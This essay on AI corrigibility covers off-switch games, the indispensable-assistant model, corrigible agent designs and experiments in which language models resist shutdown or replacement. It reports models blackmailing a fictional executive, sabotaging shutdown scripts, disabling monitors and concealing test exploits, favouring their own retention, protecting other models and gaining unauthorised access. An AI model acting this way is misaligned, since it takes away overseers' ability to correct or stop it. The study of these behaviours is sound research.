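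The proof is easiest if the human sees exactly what the AI sees. She can then work out what the AI would have done and do it herself when asked, so leaving the decision to her doesn't lower the payoff. If the AI has only a degraded version of her information, the proof compares the game with one in which the AI has the full version. Better information can't lower the best achievable payoff, and always waiting is optimal in this improved game. But always waiting doesn't depend on what the AI sees, so it earns the same payoff in the original game and must be optimal there too.

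The original off-switch game is an example of this because the AI knows nothing about the action's value that the human doesn't. In the file deletion game, if the woman could read the code, the assistant's best policy would be to ask every time, and the average payoff would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2. If the assistant could read the version number, the average payoff would also be 2, and the assistant would never have to ask.

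### More information, fewer questions

An AI does not always ask more often when the human learns more or the AI learns less, although these two extremes suggest it would. Garber and colleagues show this with a variant that has three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code. The assistant sees the type.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
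| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the woman sees only the first digit of the version number. If it is 1, the possible payoffs are 1, −5, −2 and 3, which average −0.75, so she refuses. If it is 2, she agrees. The assistant asks her about both types, and the average payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1. It has no reason to bypass her, because running type A without asking would change the total by 1 − 2 = −1, and running type B without asking would change it by −5 + 3 = −2.

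Now suppose the woman sees the full number. If the assistant keeps asking as before, she refuses on 1.0, where the average payoff is −2, and agrees on 1.1, where it is +0.5. The shared payoff rises to (−2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 7/6. But both her answers are wrong for type A, since she blocks the +1 and allows the −2. If the assistant runs type A without asking, it recovers the +1 and the payoff rises to 8/6, or 4/3. This policy is the unique optimum. Giving the woman more information therefore raises the shared payoff but leads the assistant to ask about one type of code instead of two.

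Information matters here because it determines the sets of states in which the principal and the assistant can take the action. Once the principal knows the full version number, they can run the code in every state except the one worth −5. They couldn't do this before, and it requires the assistant to stop asking about type A. In other games, using a newly available set requires the assistant to ask more.

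Garber and colleagues illustrate a less informed AI with an assistant that fixes bugs for a programmer, who is equally likely to be a novice or an expert. With few, some or many bugs, its help is worth 2, 3 or 4 to a novice and −4, −1 or 2 to an expert. An assistant that can distinguish all three cases asks first when there are few or some bugs, and goes ahead without asking when there are many, because everyone then wants the help. Its average payoff is 11/6, the highest possible. An assistant that can't tell "some" from "many" has to treat them alike. Always asking would average 9/6, because experts would always refuse. Asking only when there are few bugs averages 10/6, although the assistant then sometimes helps an expert who would be better off without it.

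In Garber and colleagues' game, better information never lowers the payoff of the best joint plan, but it can increase or decrease the number of questions the AI asks. A designer who gives the supervisor better information to make the AI more deferential may therefore make it less deferential.

### Messages

Letting the two sides talk is an obvious remedy if the problem comes from what each can't see. Garber and colleagues add a round of cheap talk, messages that don't themselves affect the payoff and that the receiver cannot verify. Neither side has a reason to lie, because they share a payoff. If the AI has enough different messages to report everything it has observed, its observations become redundant, and always waiting is optimal again. In the file deletion game, the assistant only needs to say "legacy" or "modern". The woman then approves only what fits, and the payoff is 2. If she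 can report everything she has observed, the AI never needs to ask.

A channel too narrow for a full report can reduce deference. In the example that Garber and colleagues use to prove this, always asking ties with the plan that asks less, but a small change to the payoffs removes the tie. Take four versions and three types of code, all equally likely:

| | Type X | Type Y | Type Z |
|---|---|---|---|
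| Version 1 | +5 | −10 | −2 |
| Version 2 | −10 | +5 | −2 |
| Version 3 | −10 | −10 | +3 |
| Version 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

Without messages, the assistant does best to ask about everything. The human approves only on version 4, and the twelve states yield a total of 30. With two words, the assistant can use one for X and the other for Y, which lets the human also approve X on version 1 and Y on version 2. No word is left for Z. If Z shared a word with Y, she would approve both on versions 2 and 4, and the total would be 38. Running Z without asking yields 39, so the assistant does that. A third word lets it ask about everything again, for a total of 43.

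If the AI asks only about modern code, and the human knows this policy, then the question itself tells her that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores this clue and relies only on her own observation. She would give the same answers as a human who uses the clue in the file deletion game, its variant and the bug-fixing example, so the AI bypasses her just as often in all three. But giving such a human more information can lower the shared payoff, so the AI may have a reason to keep her less informed.

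*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) shows how much can be lost when a human doesn't treat a robot's question as evidence of a hazard. A warehouse robot proposes a fast retrieval from a high shelf, and its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, which the operator can't see. To an operator who minds the damage, the retrieval is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so she expects +49 and would approve. If she would reason the same way after the robot asked her, asking would change nothing and reduce the payoff by 100, so the robot goes ahead and the load is likely to fall. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she stops the retrieval when it asks. Even if the robot thinks there is only a 50% chance that she minds the damage, asking only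 when there is a hazard is worth 0.3 × (420 − 100) = 96 more on average than never asking.

The accident depends partly on Tong's rules, under which the robot can only proceed or ask. In Garber and colleagues' game, it could also abandon the retrieval on its own. Tong's model relaxes two of their assumptions, since asking carries a penalty and the game can run for many rounds. Over time, the operator learns about the hazard from fallen loads, or from the robot's questions even if she disregards each one when the robot asks it.

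### What the model assumes

Garber and colleagues assume a single round, a rational human, free feedback and a game whose structure both sides know. Playing several rounds could change the result considerably. If the assistant sees what happens when it runs legacy code, it learns the version number. From then on it knows everything the human knows and doesn't need to ask.

Human error matters less in this example. For modern code, asking is worth 2.5 − 5p when the human errs with probability p, so the assistant asks as long as she errs less than half the time.

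The assumption that the game is common knowledge is harder to satisfy. Suppose legacy code on version 2.0 destroys the wrong files, for a payoff of −9, and the woman knows this but the assistant believes the payoff is −1. If the assistant always asked, she would refuse on both versions and the payoff would be 0. If it ran legacy code without asking, the average payoff would be at best (3 − 9 + 5)/4 = −1/4.

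The results also describe optimal plans, which a real system may never find. Garber and colleagues prove that deciding whether a plan can reach a given payoff is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

### Is this avoiding shutdown?

*The Oversight Game* (2025), a related model of when an AI should ask and a human should check, summarises the finding as private information leading "even aligned agents to resist shutdown". There is a case for this wording, because the assistant takes away the woman's chance to stop it on the grounds that her using that chance would lower the payoff. On version 2.0, she would have stopped the legacy code if she had known what it was. Garber and colleagues add that a formal payoff may not capture everything she cares about, so the plan that maximises it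 may not be the one she would want.

In the plan's favor, it raises her own expected payoff from 1 to 7/4, and she would presumably agree to it if someone explained it beforehand. People often give standing permissions like this. The model gives her only one chance to intervene, so running code without asking is equivalent in the model to disabling the switch. A real assistant could run legacy code without asking and still leave her a working stop button.

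An AI that asks less doesn't always bypass the human. Garber and colleagues count an AI as waiting less when it waits after fewer observations, even if it switches itself off instead. In one of their examples, removing the human's only means of sending a message makes the AI ask less, but the AI also stops acting without permission altogether. Something similar happens in the file deletion game if the woman dislikes being bypassed, so that each instance lowers the shared payoff by 1.2. The best plan is then to discard legacy code without asking, which yields 5/4, more than the 1 from always asking.

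"Acting without approval" is therefore more accurate when she has agreed to the plan and can check the payoffs behind it. If she can't check them, she can't tell a helpful bypass from a harmful one, so the stronger wording is a reasonable warning.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes an agent that waits for approval regardless of what it and the human each know. It gives waiting the greatest weight, followed by keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and finally doing the task. As in the layered design of Benavoli and colleagues, no task payoff can make up for a failure to wait. This agent does not share the human's utility function, because it values waiting for its own sake. Nayebi also proves that an agent can be corrigible without benefiting the human, or the reverse. The design is guaranteed to benefit her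 on average only if she stops the agent whenever she expects its action to be worse than shutdown, and if shutdown itself is harmless on average.

In the file deletion game, always waiting lowers the average payoff by 3/4 if the assistant cannot tell the human anything about the code. But Nayebi's agent can send truthful messages. If it tells the human the type of code before asking, the payoff is 2, which is more than the assistant could get by bypassing the human.

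## The assistant that makes itself indispensable

An assistant that obeys every order to shut down can still affect whether anyone gives the order. Carey and Everitt (2023) point out in *Human Control* that it can do this by ensuring that people would lose so much without it that a well-informed person would never want to stop it.

Suppose the owner of a small firm hands her orders and payroll to an AI assistant. Her utility before the assistant arrived was 0. The assistant can retire the firm's old system or keep it running as well, which lowers her utility by 2. The owner then sees whether the assistant works well or badly and decides whether to shut the assistant down.

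| | Runs, and works well | Runs, but works badly | Shuts down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system kept | +6 | −5 | 0 |
| Old system retired | +8 | −3 | −8 |

If the assistant works badly and the old system is still there, she shuts the assistant down and is back at 0. If the old system is gone, shutting the assistant down would leave her staff unpaid, so she accepts −3. She is then worse off than if she had never had the assistant, even though it has not deceived her, it would have obeyed her, and she has chosen the better of her two options.

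An assistant that shares its principal's utility function would keep the old system if it knew that it would work badly itself. But if it is 90% confident that it will work well, it expects a utility of 5.4 from keeping the old system and 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 3 = 6.9 from retiring it. It therefore retires the old system, making itself indispensable for her benefit. An assistant whose only goal was to keep running would also retire the old system.

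### The causal paths

Carey and Everitt represent the situation as an influence diagram with two decisions by the AI and a path running through both:

first decision → human's request → second decision → shutdown → utility

The AI's second decision is whether to comply. Shutdown is a separate node because an AI may be willing to stop but unable to, for example if its first decision created other programs that carry on the work. The AI counts as shut down only when those programs have stopped too.

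The indispensable assistant adds a variable, the cost of shutting down, with two arrows leading out of it:

retiring the old system → cost of shutdown → owner's request

retiring the old system → cost of shutdown → utility

The indispensable assistant prevents a shutdown by making shutdown less valuable to its principal, who then correctly decides not to request it. An assistant could instead hide its faults, which would change what she believes, or ignore her requests, which would break the link between request and shutdown.

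### Obedience, vigilance and caution

An agent is obedient if it is certain to shut down when someone requests it. The definition assumes that the request is made, so it also covers requests the human would not actually have made.

A human is vigilant if she requests shutdown whenever, given her information, she should expect continuing to be worse than shutting down. She may also request it at other times. An agent ensures vigilance if the human is certain to be vigilant under its policy.

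The indispensable assistant is obedient and ensures vigilance, so Carey and Everitt add a third requirement, caution. An agent is cautious if the expected utility of shutting it down is at least 0. An assistant that keeps the old system meets this requirement, but one that retires it does not, because shutting it down would then have an expected utility of −8. They call an agent that meets all three requirements shutdown instructable. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) contrasts this with its own weaker standard, under which an agent may resist for a while, or improperly influence the decision, as long as it shuts down later.

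A shutdown instructable agent is guaranteed to be beneficial, meaning that the human's expected utility is at least 0. Writing $U_{S=0}$ for her utility if the agent shuts down, the proof is

$$\mathbb{E}[U] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \;\geq\; 0$$

The first inequality follows from vigilance and obedience. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutdown, the principal asks the agent to stop and it does, so she always gets at least the shutdown value. The second inequality is the caution condition. Once the old system is gone, the first inequality still holds but the second fails, so an outcome of −3 is possible.

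The guarantee is modest because zero is only the level the principal started from. An assistant can count as cautious even if she would hate to lose it, as long as losing it leaves her no worse off than when she started. Caution is also measured on average, so an agent counts as cautious if shutdown is worth +1 in 99 cases out of 100 and −50 in the other, although in that one case she may not dare to stop it.

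### Shutdown alignment and non-obstruction

Vigilance requires constant supervision, so Carey and Everitt define a second property, shutdown alignment. An agent is shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever a vigilant human would need to ask it to, whether or not she asks. Every shutdown instructable agent is shutdown aligned, and any agent that is both cautious and shutdown aligned is beneficial.

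Conversely, shutdown alignment implies a weak form of shutdown instructability, but only under restrictions. Suppose the agent is cautious, doesn't shut down indiscriminately, controls whether shutdown happens, and cannot rule out that its principal needs it to stop when she is not vigilant or has asked for shutdown. It can then be shutdown aligned only by letting her give an accurate instruction and following it. Such an agent obeys the orders she actually gives but might disobey others she could have given.

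Without those restrictions, a shutdown-aligned agent can take control away from her. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user tells it. It can still work out what the user wants from the distorted instruction, so it stops whenever it should. But if the user's values changed and they simply wanted to be obeyed, the chatbot would give them a utility of −1, compared with 0 for shutting down.

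The chatbot fails non-obstruction, a test for this problem that Alexander Turner proposed in 2020. An agent passes if the human would still do at least as well as under shutdown even after her values changed and her behaviour changed with them. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent passes for every change that leaves her vigilant if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

The indispensable assistant satisfies non-obstruction, because non-obstruction does not require caution. Suppose the owner decides that no AI should handle her payroll, and now values keeping the assistant running at −20. She orders it to stop, it obeys, and she gets −8. Shutting it down would also give her −8, so the assistant has not obstructed her, even though she would have had 0 if it had kept the old system.

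### What the algorithms secure

Carey and Everitt compare three earlier algorithms with one of their own. If the task is to maximise the owner's utility and the assistant is 90% confident, none of the earlier algorithms would keep the old system in the example.

Utility indifference compensates the agent for whatever it loses when the shutdown order comes, so the agent makes its first decision as if no order will come. If the old system stays, the principal withholds the order only if the assistant works well, which is worth 6. If the old system goes, she never gives the order, and the average outcome is worth 6.9, so the assistant retires the old system. Utility indifference does secure weak shutdown instructability, but only under several assumptions. One of them, that every policy open to the agent is cautious, excludes indispensable assistants.

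A causally indifferent agent plans for both the world where the order comes and the world where it doesn't, but ignores its own influence on which occurs. It prepares to obey and avoids creating programs that would outlast it. It is fully shutdown instructable if its plan also happens to be cautious and to ensure vigilance. In the example, the agent prefers retiring the old system by 6.9 to 4.9 when it plans for the world without an order, and its plan for the other world requires only that it stop. Indifference doesn't guarantee vigilance either. In one of the paper's counterexamples, both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate an overseer, who then sometimes fails to request a shutdown she wants, and her expected utility is −1/4.

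Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the design behind the off-switch game, is meant to produce shutdown alignment. It succeeds if the agent knows the human's preferences, sees everything she sees and controls its own shutdown, and if she never asks it to shut down needlessly. When the agent has to rely on a model of her, the design can fail badly. In another counterexample, the agent does slightly better by distorting her report of what she wants and then correcting for the distortion. If its model of the distortion is wrong, her expected utility is −2/3, compared with +2/3 if it left her report undistorted and did what she asked.

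The new algorithm, constrained optimisation, maximises the task reward using only policies that are obedient and cautious and that ensure vigilance. If any such policy exists, the result is shutdown instructable, and in the example the assistant keeps the old system. But vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function, and Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who had that function could just build an agent to maximise it. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits in front of her to support vigilance, and penalising large or irreversible effects to support caution.

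### What the agent can still influence

A shutdown-instructable agent can't use threats, deception or withheld information to avoid shutdown, but it can still influence the human's mood, preferences and instructions about anything else. Carey and Everitt imagine an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. In the firm, an assistant worth +6 could talk the owner into a pointless upgrade that costs her 5. She would still be better off letting it run, so vigilance wouldn't require her to stop it.

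The agent may also manipulate its principal into vigilance, for instance by alarming her until she presses the shutdown button too readily. Soares and colleagues' account of corrigibility forbids an agent from causing its own shutdown. Thorstad drops that requirement because he doesn't assume that encouraging shutdown is undesirable when an agent's actions would lead to catastrophe.

Dependence can also grow without manipulation or any one decision like retiring the old system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes organisations that keep the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but have no workable alternative to it, perhaps because their people no longer know how to run things without it. Its remedies are independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested switchover procedures. If such measures reduced the loss from shutdown in the example from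 8 to 2, the owner would stop a badly working assistant, since −2 is better than −3.

### Ranking control above the task

Nayebi's design doesn't need the human's true utility function because it scores each of the agent's five priorities separately. The agent scores +1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting or switching itself off. It is penalised for reducing the human's access to the switch. Its messages score +1 if all of them are true and −1 otherwise. The fourth utility penalises large or irreversible effects, measured by how much an action changes what could be achieved on a range of other goals. The fifth, the task utility, must lie between −B and B.

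The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights α₁ to α₅ in decreasing order. The gaps between them have to be large enough that no gain lower down can pay for a loss higher up. For waiting, the condition is

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$$

Suppose the task result is worth between −8 and 8, and the weights are 70, 50, 40, 35 and 1. An agent that waits scores at least 70 − 40 − 35 − 8 = −13, even if it has lied, had the largest possible impact and got the worst task result. An agent that doesn't wait scores at most −70 + 40 + 8 = −22. Waiting therefore scores higher whatever the agent believes about the task or the human.

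Nayebi applies similar comparisons to lying and impact in the single-step theorem, and proves that every optimal policy waits, leaves the switch usable, sends only true messages, has the least possible impact and, within those limits, does the task as well as it can. The theorem holds even if the human makes mistakes, but it assumes that waiting is always possible and never damages the switch. The single-step proof therefore doesn't need the utility for preserving the switch, because waiting already preserves it.

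Finite weights are enough here because there is one task with a limited payoff. Benavoli and colleagues show that they can fail when tasks accumulate. If obeying earns a bonus of 10 and each task is worth 3, four tasks outweigh the bonus. An infinite bonus also fails, because adding any task value to infinity gives the same total, so the agent can't tell a good task from a bad one. Their solution is to compare options on obedience first and consider the task only to break ties. Nayebi extends his theorem to many rounds by bounding the influence of later rewards. But if the agent values each round at least half as much as the one before, larger weights alone aren't enough, and designers must also cap the rewards.

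### Corrigible but harmful, beneficial but incorrigible

Nayebi uses two small examples to prove that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. In the first, the task is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and the human approves everything. The agent waits, tells the truth, receives permission and does the task, for a value of −2. In the second, the task is always worth slightly more than 0 and shutdown is worth 0. The agent disables the shutdown switch and acts without telling the human anything. She benefits, but the agent fails the requirements to wait for approval, preserve the switch and inform her truthfully.

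Making the human in the first example vigilant would raise the result only to −1, because shutdown itself does harm. He therefore borrows both vigilance and caution from Carey and Everitt for his guarantee of benefit. But he assumes caution as a fact about the situation, whereas they require it of the agent's policy. The difference doesn't matter in the single-step game, because the agent has no earlier move that could make shutdown more harmful. It matters in the version with many rounds, because the assumption covers only the starting state, and an agent could make itself indispensable later.

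The fourth utility might prevent this. If "the firm can run its payroll without the assistant" is among the goals used to measure impact, retiring the old system carries a penalty that no task value can offset. If the designer left that goal out, the assistant may propose retiring the system, truthfully explain that this saves 2, and get the owner's approval.

### The price of control

Nayebi's agent departs from its principal's utility function by giving control priority over the task, however little she values being able to stop it.

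In the example, keeping the old system leaves her 1.5 worse off if the assistant is right to be 90% confident. If assistants of this kind work well only half the time, keeping the old system is worth 3 and retiring it is worth 2.5, so keeping it leaves her 0.5 better off. With these numbers, the constraint benefits her on average only if she thinks the assistant is more than three times as likely to be overconfident in this way as to be right.

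Higher stakes change this. Suppose that once the old system is gone, she loses 100 if the assistant works badly, whether it runs or stops. An assistant that is 99% confident it works well still retires the system, because it expects her to gain about 1. If it should have been only 90% confident, retiring the system gives her an expected loss of 8.2. Caution is then better for her if she thinks the chance of such overconfidence is above about 11%.

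Strict priorities can also make an agent useless if they are too broad. Benavoli and colleagues point out that an absolute rule against killing might stop a robot from driving to fetch coffee, since every drive carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider "shut down when told" more manageable because it is clear and people can prepare for the consequences. Airlines, for example, have a qualified pilot ready to take over from the autopilot, but an assistant that makes itself indispensable removes this kind of preparation.

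Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, argues that making an agent corrigible need not make it perform worse. His method scores each action by how well it would serve the original goal if the agent could refuse all shutdowns and changes of goal without loss, then adds a small bonus for accepting them. The agent has no reason to try to prevent an order it could have refused without loss, and the bonus leads it to accept. He proves that the agent performs as well as one with the original goal until someone requests a change.

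He also tested the idea by giving three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The models were told that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to exploit the tests. When told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time, but only 1% with the transformed goal. They still exploited the tests in about 92% of cases, but attempts to disguise this in their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%.

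Hudson's transformation ensures that the assistant obeys, but its vigilance and caution still depend on its original goal. If that goal is the owner's utility function, the assistant would retire the old system, because the expected utility is 6.9 if it does and 4.9 if it keeps the system. It would then obey an order that would harm the owner too much for her to give. In this example, all of the lost usefulness comes from caution and none from obedience.

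The owner could instead keep the old system out of the assistant's control and pay the 2 herself. The assistant's utility function could then stay identical to hers, but an assistant that is 90% confident would have a reason to talk her out of this arrangement.

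## Language models told that they will be replaced

The formal games specify each agent's utility function, so researchers can calculate how much staying switched on is worth to the agent. Nobody knows whether a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, has a utility function, or what it would be. Experimenters therefore state a goal in the prompt, the text that gives the model its task, and observe what the model does when it learns that it will be shut down or replaced. By varying whether the people in the scenario share that goal, they can compare how the model behaves when it agrees with its principal and when it doesn't.

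Russell's coffee robot is an example of an agent that has only instrumental reasons to stay on. Suppose the coffee it fetches is worth 10 units of utility. Staying on is worth 10 if nobody else will fetch the coffee, and nothing if a replacement with the same goal would fetch it equally well. If the replacement's coffee would be worth 12 and the changeover would reduce utility by 1, the robot should favour the replacement. If a model resists an equally good successor that shares its goal, there must be another explanation. The model may assign a low probability to the prompt's claims about the successor, it may be imitating a fictional character, or training may have given it a preference for its own continuation.

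### Blackmail in a fictional company

In June 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 leading models in simulated jobs. Its best-known scenario takes place at a fictional firm called Summit Bridge, where the model has access to the company's email. Some messages reveal that the firm will shut the model down, and others that the executive responsible is having an affair. The instructions also told the model to weigh the long-term consequences of its actions, as Palat notes in *Did internet's 'evil AI' stories shape Claude’s blackmail behaviour?*

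*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that blackmail rates reached 79% to 96% and that models often disobeyed direct commands not to do harm. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports blackmail, corporate spying or similar conduct in most of the models, but notes that the researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options.

In a follow-up by Gomez, ten models were given an option missing from the original scenario, an externally governed channel for escalating their concerns, and the blackmail rate fell from 38.73% to 1.21%. This drop would be expected from instrumental reasoning, since an agent that uses blackmail only as a means should stop when a better means is available. But it would also be expected if the models had treated the original scenario as a story with only one possible plot.

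In these scenarios, a model may face a conflict between its stated goal and the firm's plans, a threat of replacement, or both. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* points out that the threat alone sometimes led to blackmail. This suggests a motive beyond the stated goal, but it isn't conclusive, because a model may still infer that its successor would do the job worse. In Gomez's follow-up, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 used sensitive information coercively even with no goal conflict and no imminent threat, so neither protecting a goal nor avoiding replacement explains their behavior.

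### A successor with the same goal

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that holds the successor's objective fixed. The experimenters trained different variants of a model to identify with its weights (the numbers that training produces), the single running instance, its model family, its goal, or its preferences. A successor can carry on the model's goal or preferences, but it can't be the same running instance.

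Each variant then had some influence over how its successor was built. One option would have kept the old model in authority after its retirement. Models without the identity training never chose it. Variants that identified with weights or an instance chose it 4% of the time, those that identified with a family or goal 8–10%, and those that identified with preferences 17%. In a second scenario, the successor's objective and attributes were fixed, and the model decided only how much of each self-conception to put into the successor's training. If a successor could carry on a variant's self-conception, the variant mostly installed that one.

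The robot in the coffee example would have no reason to do this, since its successor will pursue the same objective either way. The experiment therefore shows that a model can try to shape its successor even when its stated goal is safe. But the experimenters had trained the self-conceptions into these variants, so the rates don't indicate how often an ordinary model would behave this way. The models were also trying to have something of themselves continue after retirement, rather than resisting retirement itself.

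*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model the benchmark scores of a deployed system and of a candidate to replace it. The candidate's average score is higher by up to 5 percentage points. The model recommends whether to make the replacement twice, once in the role of the deployed system and once in the role of the candidate. An agent that cares only about performance and switching costs should give the same answer both times. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model recommends keeping the deployed system when it has that role, but recommends replacing it when it is the candidate.

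Most of the 23 models had rates above 40% over 1,000 scenarios. GPT-5.2 had a rate of 61.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 3.5%. Models in the deployed role often cited switching costs or operational risks that were not in the prompt, but dismissed the same costs when they were the candidate. The effect was strongest when the candidate was only slightly better.

Random answering doesn't explain the result. A model that answered at random would score 25%, but it would also argue against its own role 25% of the time, and Migliarini and colleagues found that models very rarely did this. Advocacy might explain the result, because a model that argued for whatever role the prompt gave it would score 100% even if it had no stake in its own survival.

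More reasoning before the answer lowered the rate. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 85.6% with reasoning turned off to 41.6% with it on. If careful means-end reasoning had produced the preference for staying, one would expect more reasoning to strengthen it. Describing the successor as a continuation of the model also lowered the rate, while describing the successor as a competitor raised the rate. An agent concerned only with performance would ignore both descriptions, since the benchmark scores are the same.

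### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, an independent AI safety organisation, tested shutdown without any emails or affairs. Its models worked through a series of maths problems on a simulated computer. Partway through, a message told them that asking for the next problem would cause the computer to shut down. In one version the prompt had also told them to allow this. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, gives the number of runs out of 100 in which each model sabotaged the shutdown in the first tests, from May 2025:

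| Model | Prompt without the instruction to allow shutdown | Prompt with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 79 | 7 |
| codex-mini | 30 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 0 |

One sentence in the prompt thus removed most, but not all, of o3's resistance. Later tests gave less consistent results. News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* reports that Grok 4 resisted in 92.6% of runs at first and in 72% when the prompt explicitly told it to give shutdown priority. When the same command appeared in the system prompt, where developers put instructions with higher authority, the rate rose to 97%. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* reports that models also resisted more often when they learned that they would never run again. This could reflect a preference for survival or an attempt to finish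 the task, since a model that never runs again cannot finish it.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a re-test in a similar environment, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs per condition. The researchers counted a model as compliant only if it asked for the next problem immediately, so many of the non-compliant runs involved no sabotage. The model might, for example, try to hand in its answers early.

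| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Prompt says to comply with a shutdown message | 84% |
| Prompt says that shutdown outranks every other instruction | 100% |
| Same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original prompt, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The last three conditions also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. Having no failures in 1,000 runs gives 95% confidence that the true rate of resistance in that exact set-up is below about 0.3%. Google DeepMind does not claim that its wording would work elsewhere, and Palisade's clearer instructions were less effective than Google DeepMind's even in Palisade's own environment.

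The condition where shutdown comes after the task is the most relevant to an agent that shares its principal's goal. After the models have answered, staying on contributes nothing to the task, and all three models stopped, as one would expect if their earlier resistance was instrumental. In the replacement condition, the prompt also gave shutdown priority, so the result shows only that the instruction outweighed any preference the models had.

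### Five explanations

The Google DeepMind researchers attribute the resistance to ambiguous instructions. The user had asked the model to solve the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would keep it from solving them, without saying which mattered more. In the version with a shutdown warning, every time the model did not comply, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. The researchers see the resistance more as a risk of accidents than as evidence of a model pursuing its own agenda.

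A commenter on the write-up replied that this was still the worrying kind of means-end reasoning, because the model worked out that shutdown would interfere with its goal and acted accordingly. The commenter argued that a clear instruction can override that reasoning in one situation, but developers can't write one for every harmful act that might serve some goal. One of the researchers answered that the results required only "narrow" reasoning about the current task and gave no evidence that training had produced a general tendency toward self-preservation. The commenter rejected the distinction, because a means is convergent precisely when the same narrow reasoning leads to it in many tasks.

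The two explanations are compatible, because ambiguity can explain why the model ranked the maths above the shutdown and means-end reasoning can explain what it did next. An agent that shares its principal's utility function could behave the same way if it wrongly believed the principal cared more about the answers than about the shutdown.

Palisade's researchers say they never attributed the behaviour to a survival motive. They agree with their critics that much of it comes from something like a drive to complete tasks, which training could produce by rewarding completion. Such a drive would explain why models still sometimes resist after being told to allow shutdown. The same tendency may matter outside shutdown experiments. Claude models have gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, in incidents that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes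 partly to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Role-play is a more plausible explanation for the blackmail. Anthropic believes the behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. A model trained on many stories about threatened machines may continue the scenario as those stories would. A University of California experiment provides similar evidence. tportal's *AI agenti nisu neutralni*, a Croatian news report, describes how seven models often protected another model from shutdown, although nobody had told them to and it conflicted with their task. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused openly to shut the other model down, on the grounds that this would be unethical or harmful. A drive to finish the task would have led to the opposite behaviour, and the models' own survival was not at stake.

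The models may also have recognised that they were in a test, which can raise or lower the measured rate of resistance. In Google DeepMind's study, Gemini considered in its reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of non-compliant runs without a warning and 89% of those with one. A model that treats the shutdown as a puzzle may resist more than it would in a real shutdown. In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, however, the models blackmailed more often when they treated the situation as real in their reasoning.

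### Lessons from a chimp

*Lessons from a Chimp*, a 2025 paper by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, compares research of this kind with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would learn to form sentences, but when he reviewed the recordings, he found that trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they wanted. Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They say this research relies on striking anecdotes, often lacks controls and a clear theory, and describes models in terms of beliefs and desires that the experiments haven't established.

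Critics argue that the blackmail scenario closed off other ways to meet the goal and put the model under strong pressure, so it is weak evidence of how often a model would resort to blackmail in ordinary use. They compare the shutdown scenario to telling a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better, and say nobody would see a threat to humanity if the model wavered between the two.

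The dessert comparison fits Palisade's first prompt well, because that prompt didn't rank the two instructions, but it fits Grok 4's later results less well, because the prompt then specified which instruction took priority. Summerfield and colleagues also argue that a model capable of harm is much less worrying if it is fully compliant, because people can tell it what to do. But models in the blackmail scenario often disobeyed direct commands, so we can't assume that models will comply.

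Palisade's researchers accept part of the criticism. They say they found shutdown resistance in about the second set-up they tried, but that readers are right to ask how hard an experimenter searched before finding a behaviour. With enough searching, someone can probably find a prompt that produces almost any behaviour and another that eliminates it. The researchers consider it useful to show that a behaviour can occur, but say that doing so does not explain it.

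In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies on how well they measured what they claimed to measure and whether their results would carry over to real use. None scored highly on the second criterion. They judged self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the behavior. The studies covered systems from mid-2025 or earlier, so the verdict may not hold for later models.

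### What developers have changed

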